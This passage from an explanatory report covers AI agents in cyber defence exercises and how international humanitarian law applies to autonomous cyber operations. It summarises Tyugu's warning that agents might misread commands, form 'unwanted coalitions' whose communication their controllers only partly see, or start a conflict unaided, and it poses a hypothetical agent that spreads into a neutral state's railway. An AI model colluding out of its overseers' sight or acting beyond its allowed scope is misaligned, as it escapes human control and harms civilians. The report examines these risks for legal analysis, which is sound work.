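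Newer models have surpassed all three in the study, and OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 series, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current agent would plan. Better models might make fewer things up. The staffing problem could be partly due to missing information, and a list of recent team sizes might help.

### AI agents under attack

The closest thing to a field report is Pihelgas and Raido Karro's account of the 2026 Partners' Run. Pihelgas has played in a joint AI Research Team from armasuisse, the CCDCOE and the Netherlands Defence Academy. The team has experimented with AI models at the exercise for years and has explored using agents to sort large numbers of alerts, add background information and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt a service.

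In one experiment, several machines had the same vulnerability. An agent on each machine found it independently, but at slightly different times. If the first agent had shared its finding, the others could have found the flaw much sooner. Pihelgas and Karro therefore expect the next step to be several specialised agents that work together, for example on detection, log analysis and advice on repairs.

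The account is good evidence that agents have worked on exercise networks and found real flaws there, though Dynatrace, the company that hosts it, sells monitoring software. The account contains no scores, and it is still unclear how many attacks the agents stopped, how many false alarms they raised and how much human help they needed.

Answering these questions would take repeated tests under the same conditions. In 2025, Dijk and colleagues proposed an environment for such tests, in which automated attackers could also face automated defenders. The Swiss researchers have since partnered with CybExer, a company that meets part of this need by giving them a realistic network and data for testing their prototypes.

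## How does the law apply to autonomous cyber operations?

An agent that goes wrong in Locked Shields can only harm an isolated exercise network. In a real conflict it could stop trains or cut off a hospital, and someone would have to be held responsible. States agree that existing international law covers both cyber operations and autonomous weapons, but they disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks. Software can also act too fast for a person to review each decision.

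### What makes a cyber capability autonomous

In 2019 the centre published a working paper on the subject by Liivoja, Maarja Naagel and Ann Väljataga. A book followed, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021). In both, software is an autonomous cyber capability if it can perform a task without real-time interaction with a human operator. A program can be autonomous in only some of its functions. For example, it might search a network by itself but need an operator's permission to delete anything.

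This definition leaves no sharp line between automatic and autonomous software. Tim McFarland, who wrote the book's chapter on the concept, rejects attempts to draw one, since even a thermostat responds to its surroundings unaided. In practice, people call a system autonomous when they can't foresee the exact steps it will take. A firewall that applies fixed rules is closer to automatic. An intrusion prevention system is more autonomous if it assesses whether activity is malicious, changes the firewall's settings and repairs the damage. The programs in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge were more autonomous still, because they found and patched flaws in their own software, attacked their opponents, and chose which targets to use their limited resources on.

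McFarland also warns against saying that software "chooses" its targets. If a programmer writes an instruction to damage any database that fits a certain description, the programmer has made the choice in advance. This argument is less convincing for a language model, because nobody wrote a rule for each thing it might do. But people still decided to train the model, connect it to tools and release it, and the law is concerned with those decisions.

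### Early warnings at CyCon

*Command and Control of Cyber Weapons* (Tyugu, 2012) described future cyber weapons as intelligent agents that would plan how to achieve a commander's general goals. Tyugu, a computer scientist in Tallinn, warned that an agent might misread a command, misunderstand an unfamiliar network, or give a false alarm too high a priority. Agents working together might also form "unwanted coalitions", and their controllers would see only part of the communication between them.

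His remedies included simple command languages, strict limits on where an agent may operate, and self-destruction if it loses contact. He considered testing essential but thought it practically impossible to prove mathematically that such weapons were safe. The paper ends with a scenario, which he called rather extreme, in which agents start a cyber conflict by themselves in 2045. He saw no sign that software would soon learn to understand the world in general without supervision, but language models have since made that forecast outdated.

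According to a press report, *Cyber experts warn of 'intelligent weapons'* (2012), Tyugu also told the conference that defensive programs built to counter malware could themselves spark a conflict. Liivoja and Väljataga reach a similar view on legal grounds. Offensive tools are usually built for a single operation, so lawyers can study the target and the likely effects beforehand. A defensive agent that strikes back inside other people's networks has to identify the threat, its source and the right response on its own. It may also have to work in both peace and war, when different rules apply.

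A contributor to CyCon 2013 set a stricter test for autonomy. An autonomous agent would have an internal model of its surroundings, act over a long period and learn from experience, perhaps even changing its goals. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 in the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, fails this test because it couldn't learn and its programmers had fixed its targets. It passes the centre's broader test because it manipulated data inside the plant without live instructions. The contributor also feared that states would use autonomous agents to deny responsibility, and suggested putting identification marks in the agents' code and treating the software legally as an agent of the state.

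### When is a cyber operation an attack?

The strictest targeting rules of IHL apply only to attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, defines these as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Anyone planning an attack has to follow three main rules:

- Distinction: the target must be a military objective, so civilians and civilian objects are off limits.
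- Proportionality: the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions: the planners must take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target.

The first edition of the Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, applies these rules to cyber warfare. The second edition, Tallinn Manual 2.0, followed in 2017 and also covers peacetime. It mentions that some software can act autonomously, but doesn't examine the legal consequences.

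The drafters disagreed about how much harm a cyber operation must cause to count as an attack. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), Liivoja arranges the possible answers on a scale from 0 to 4. An invented case shows how they differ. During a war, an AI agent shuts down a server that controls a railway. The trains stop safely, nobody is hurt, and staff could restart the server without new parts. The agent then deletes the server's records.

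| View | A cyber operation is an attack if... | Who supports this | Is the shutdown an attack? | Is the deletion an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never, because it involves no violence in itself | Nobody publicly | No | No |
| 1 | It can be expected to injure people or damage physical objects | All the Tallinn Manual 2.0 experts | No | No |
| 2 | It causes a loss of function that requires new physical parts | Most of the experts; Ukraine's defence ministry | No | No |
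| 3 | It disables the system, even without physical damage | A minority of the experts; some states | Yes | No |
| 4 | It corrupts or destroys data, even if the system still works | Several states | Yes | Possibly |

Views 2 to 4 each add to the views before them. Liivoja suspects view 0 may have silent supporters among the states that refuse to discuss how IHL applies to cyber operations.

Whether the operation counts as an attack depends heavily on the details of the case. If the planners could expect the shutdown to make two trains collide, it would be an attack under every view except view 0. If the agent ruined the server's circuit boards, view 2 would be enough to classify the operation as an attack.

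On views 3 and 4, the commander has to ask whether the server is a military objective. It might be if the railway carries troops, but the commander would then have to weigh the harm to civilian passengers. On view 4, the records may need a separate assessment, because a list of ammunition shipments is a very different target from a list of passengers. On views 0 to 2, none of these targeting rules applies to either step. The commander still has a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, but lawyers dispute which other rules apply.

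The disagreement can also affect the weighing. A state that counts only physical damage might give no weight to cancelled trains or lost civilian data, even when it accepts that the operation is an attack.

Ukraine's defence ministry has been developing an internal Green Paper that combines views 1 and 2. In the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026), Colonel Inna Zavorotko, head of the ministry's international law division, calls this a middle position between a broader reading and the view of most of the Tallinn experts, who she says required physical damage. By Liivoja's account, most of the experts already treated the need for new parts as a form of damage, so the ministry's position is close to theirs.

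Zavorotko applies the Green Paper to the December 2023 operation against Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. The operation cut off about 24 million subscribers for two days and disabled relays for air-raid alerts. She concludes that it can plausibly count as an attack, but doesn't say whether Kyivstar had to replace equipment or whether anyone was hurt. The loss of air-raid alerts could link the operation to physical harm, though she doesn't make that argument. Without such a link, the outage fits view 3 better than the ministry's test.

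### How much of the problem comes from AI?

In *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations*, Pouw and Pijpers (2025) argue that people are too quick to blame AI for legal problems. Both are officers and professors at the Netherlands Defence Academy, and they presented these early findings at CyCon 2025. They argue that many of the problems either have other causes or are not specific to cyber operations. International humanitarian law has always contained vague terms, such as "excessive" harm. In cyberspace, it is hard to tell who uses a server, and soldiers and civilians may share one. Opaque AI systems cause as much trouble in drone strikes as in cyber operations.

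They then use an example to answer whether the combination creates anything new. States A and B use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. It finds and exploits targets without human help, disables several military systems and has severe knock-on effects on civilians. State A considers this an attack, so it has to apply the targeting rules. State B reads the treaty differently and does not consider it an attack, so the two states have different obligations for the same malware and the same harm.

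Pouw and Pijpers fear that states will use AI to do as much damage as possible while staying just below the threshold for an attack. The fear is reasonable, but states could do the same with manually controlled malware. AI lets them reach more targets in less time. The example mainly shows what the unsettled definition of attack allows, which supports Pouw and Pijpers' argument that AI isn't the only cause of the problem.

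### Who judges a target when software acts too fast?

Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take the precautions. Pouw and Pijpers say that people are generally involved in planning a cyber operation, but that human oversight weakens during target selection, execution and monitoring, and may disappear when AI is used.

Liivoja and Väljataga are less troubled, arguing that the law binds people and states, so the right question is whether people can comply with it while using an autonomous system. The operator may leave a required assessment to the software if it can make that assessment reliably. Otherwise people have to decide in advance, intervene during the operation or restrict where the software can act. In a chapter of their book, Eric Talbot Jensen argues that the duty to take precautions doesn't require constant human judgement.

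Tolppa argues in the Lieber Institute's *New Technologies, Armed Conflict, and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that keeping a human "in the loop" helps only if that person has the time, information, understanding and authority to reject what the system recommends. Suppose an agent finds 600 possible targets in an hour, and a legal adviser needs five minutes to assess each one. The review would take 50 hours. To keep up with the agent, the adviser would have to assess each target in six seconds, which would rarely be enough time.

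The commander could instead approve a category of targets beforehand, such as railway servers at certain addresses until midnight, and forbid the agent to touch any that also handle emergency calls. How well this works depends on how stable the network is and how reliably the agent recognises the exceptions. Advance approval is more defensible on a military network that planners have mapped than on a civilian one, where a server's use may change overnight. Tolppa similarly says of targeting in general that a system can't always tell whether circumstances have changed since someone collected the data.

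### Who is responsible for an unintended effect?

The railway agent could also spread to a neutral neighbour and stop its trains. Liivoja and Väljataga consider the lack of intent irrelevant to whether the state that deployed the agent has breached the neighbour's sovereignty. Because humans decided to use the agent, there is no need to treat the software itself as a legal actor, which the CyCon contributor proposed doing in 2013.

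Intent does matter under some other rules, including the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. A state might also argue that it made an honest mistake about the facts. Liivoja and Väljataga question how much that defence would help a state that knew the technology was unpredictable.

Cyber operations can spill across borders even without AI. Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, malware disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's armed forces also used. Zavorotko reports that nearly 9,000 subscribers of one French provider lost internet access and that a German energy company lost remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines. Over 20 governments attributed the malware to Russia.

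Liivoja and Väljataga say that autonomy doesn't fundamentally change the long-standing problem of attribution. But AI may make it harder to establish what happened inside the software. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, identifies the opacity of machine-learning models as a legal challenge. That opacity matters more for a claim that depends on what somebody intended than for the neighbour's sovereignty claim, which depends on whose agent stopped the trains.

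Prosecuting an individual for a war crime is harder because the prosecution usually has to prove knowledge and intent, while the people behind a faulty agent may only have been careless or reckless. Many people also influence how the software behaves, from developers to the commander who deploys it. Liivoja and Väljataga therefore suggest that state responsibility may be the better remedy when a state systematically misuses a technology.

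### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

If people have to make more of the legal judgements before an operation, the weapon review becomes more important. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The duty begins while they are still studying or developing it.

In a legal review of a weapon, the reviewer traditionally considers its normal use and leaves the lawyers who advise on targets to assess each strike. The two tasks are hard to separate when a cyber tool is built for one target. The UN's disarmament research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have questioned whether national reviews are ready for new technologies.

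AI systems also change after approval. If a review takes three months and the supplier updates the agent every month, the supplier will have released version 4 by the time the lawyers approve version 1. Even an unchanged agent may behave differently if the armed forces move it from railway servers to a power grid. Tolppa wants clear triggers for a new review, such as updates, retraining and use in new settings. She also wants reviewers to examine the algorithm, how operators use the system and how an enemy could deceive it.

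Anke Allenhöfer proposes building such requirements into procurement, an idea from her CyCon 2026 paper that she develops in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). Governments would break IHL compliance down into checkable criteria and exclude any product that failed to meet them. They would give extra marks for qualities such as explainability and ease of auditing. The contract would oblige the manufacturer to cooperate with repeated reviews and make any changes the reviews required. Inside the company, lawyers, ethics specialists and engineers would assess the design together at fixed points.

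Allenhöfer is lead counsel at a defence technology company and a reserve lieutenant colonel in the German armed forces. Her proposal would reward companies that invest in compliance, so her industry has an interest in it, but it would also impose enforceable duties on manufacturers. Its main strength is its timing, because training data and software architecture are difficult and expensive to change once a system is finished, and a buyer has the most influence before signing the contract.

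Extra marks only help if they carry enough weight. Suppose two bids are otherwise equal, with price worth 40% of the marks and ease of auditing worth 10%. A bid that scores 6 out of 10 on price and 10 on auditing gets 3.4 points, and loses to one that scores 9 and 2, which gets 3.8. If auditing counted for 20%, the first bid would win by 4.4 to 4.0. Allenhöfer warns that responsible companies will lose out if governments look mainly at cost, delivery and performance.

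IHL is also hard to turn into a checklist. A buyer can test whether an agent keeps a log or stops on command, but proportionality depends on the circumstances of each attack. Governments that disagree about what counts as an attack may write different requirements for the same product. Procurement also gives them less influence over tools that their own cyber units build. Allenhöfer herself presents procurement as a complement to regulation, which is the only way to set lasting and uniform standards. Within those limits, the contract terms look more useful than the scoring, because a state can't repeat a review properly if the supplier won't disclose what has changed.

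### How the law could develop

No major new treaty is expected soon. Liivoja considers broader reform of IHL unrealistic for now and expects the law to develop through operational guidance, national legislation and the positions that states publish. He considers the exact legal weight of these positions unsettled. At a minimum, they help in interpreting treaties and are evidence of what states believe the law requires. Those beliefs, together with what states actually do, form customary international law.

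In a Council of Europe publication, Agnes Kasper, head of the centre's Law Branch, counted positions on international law and cyber activities from 35 states and two international organisations. The centre helps others write theirs with its *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities* (2025), which it launched alongside UN talks that July.

Kasper and Karine Veersalu, a former researcher at the centre, have also compared the positions of NATO's members in a paper due to appear in the *NATO Legal Gazette*. ComplexDiscovery reports that most of the 32 allies have now publicly stated their views, individually or collectively, and that the paper presents the shared ones as a common baseline. This baseline would be useful in joint operations, where two allies could be in the situation of States A and B. It can't settle the attack threshold by itself, because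 agreeing on some points doesn't oblige any state to change its mind about the others.

The digital emblem, a narrower project with better prospects, is an electronic equivalent of the red cross that would mark the computers and networks of medical units that IHL already protects. The ICRC is leading the work, and the centre's Crossed Swords exercise tested the preferred design, the Authentic Digital Emblem, in 2025. Armed forces must be able to check for the emblem without revealing that they are doing so, and medical units must be able to switch it off if it puts them at risk. An autonomous agent could in principle check for it before every action, which is easier than working out from network traffic whether a server belongs to a hospital.

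The next phase, which includes testing under real conditions, began in July 2026. States could adopt the emblem through a new protocol or by revising a technical annex to Additional Protocol I, which has a simplified revision procedure. Liivoja is hopeful because the change would largely preserve the scope of existing protections. For the same reason, the emblem wouldn't cover all health data or every humanitarian organisation. He warns that being open about these limits could weaken support for the project, but that playing them down would cause confusion and disappointment later.
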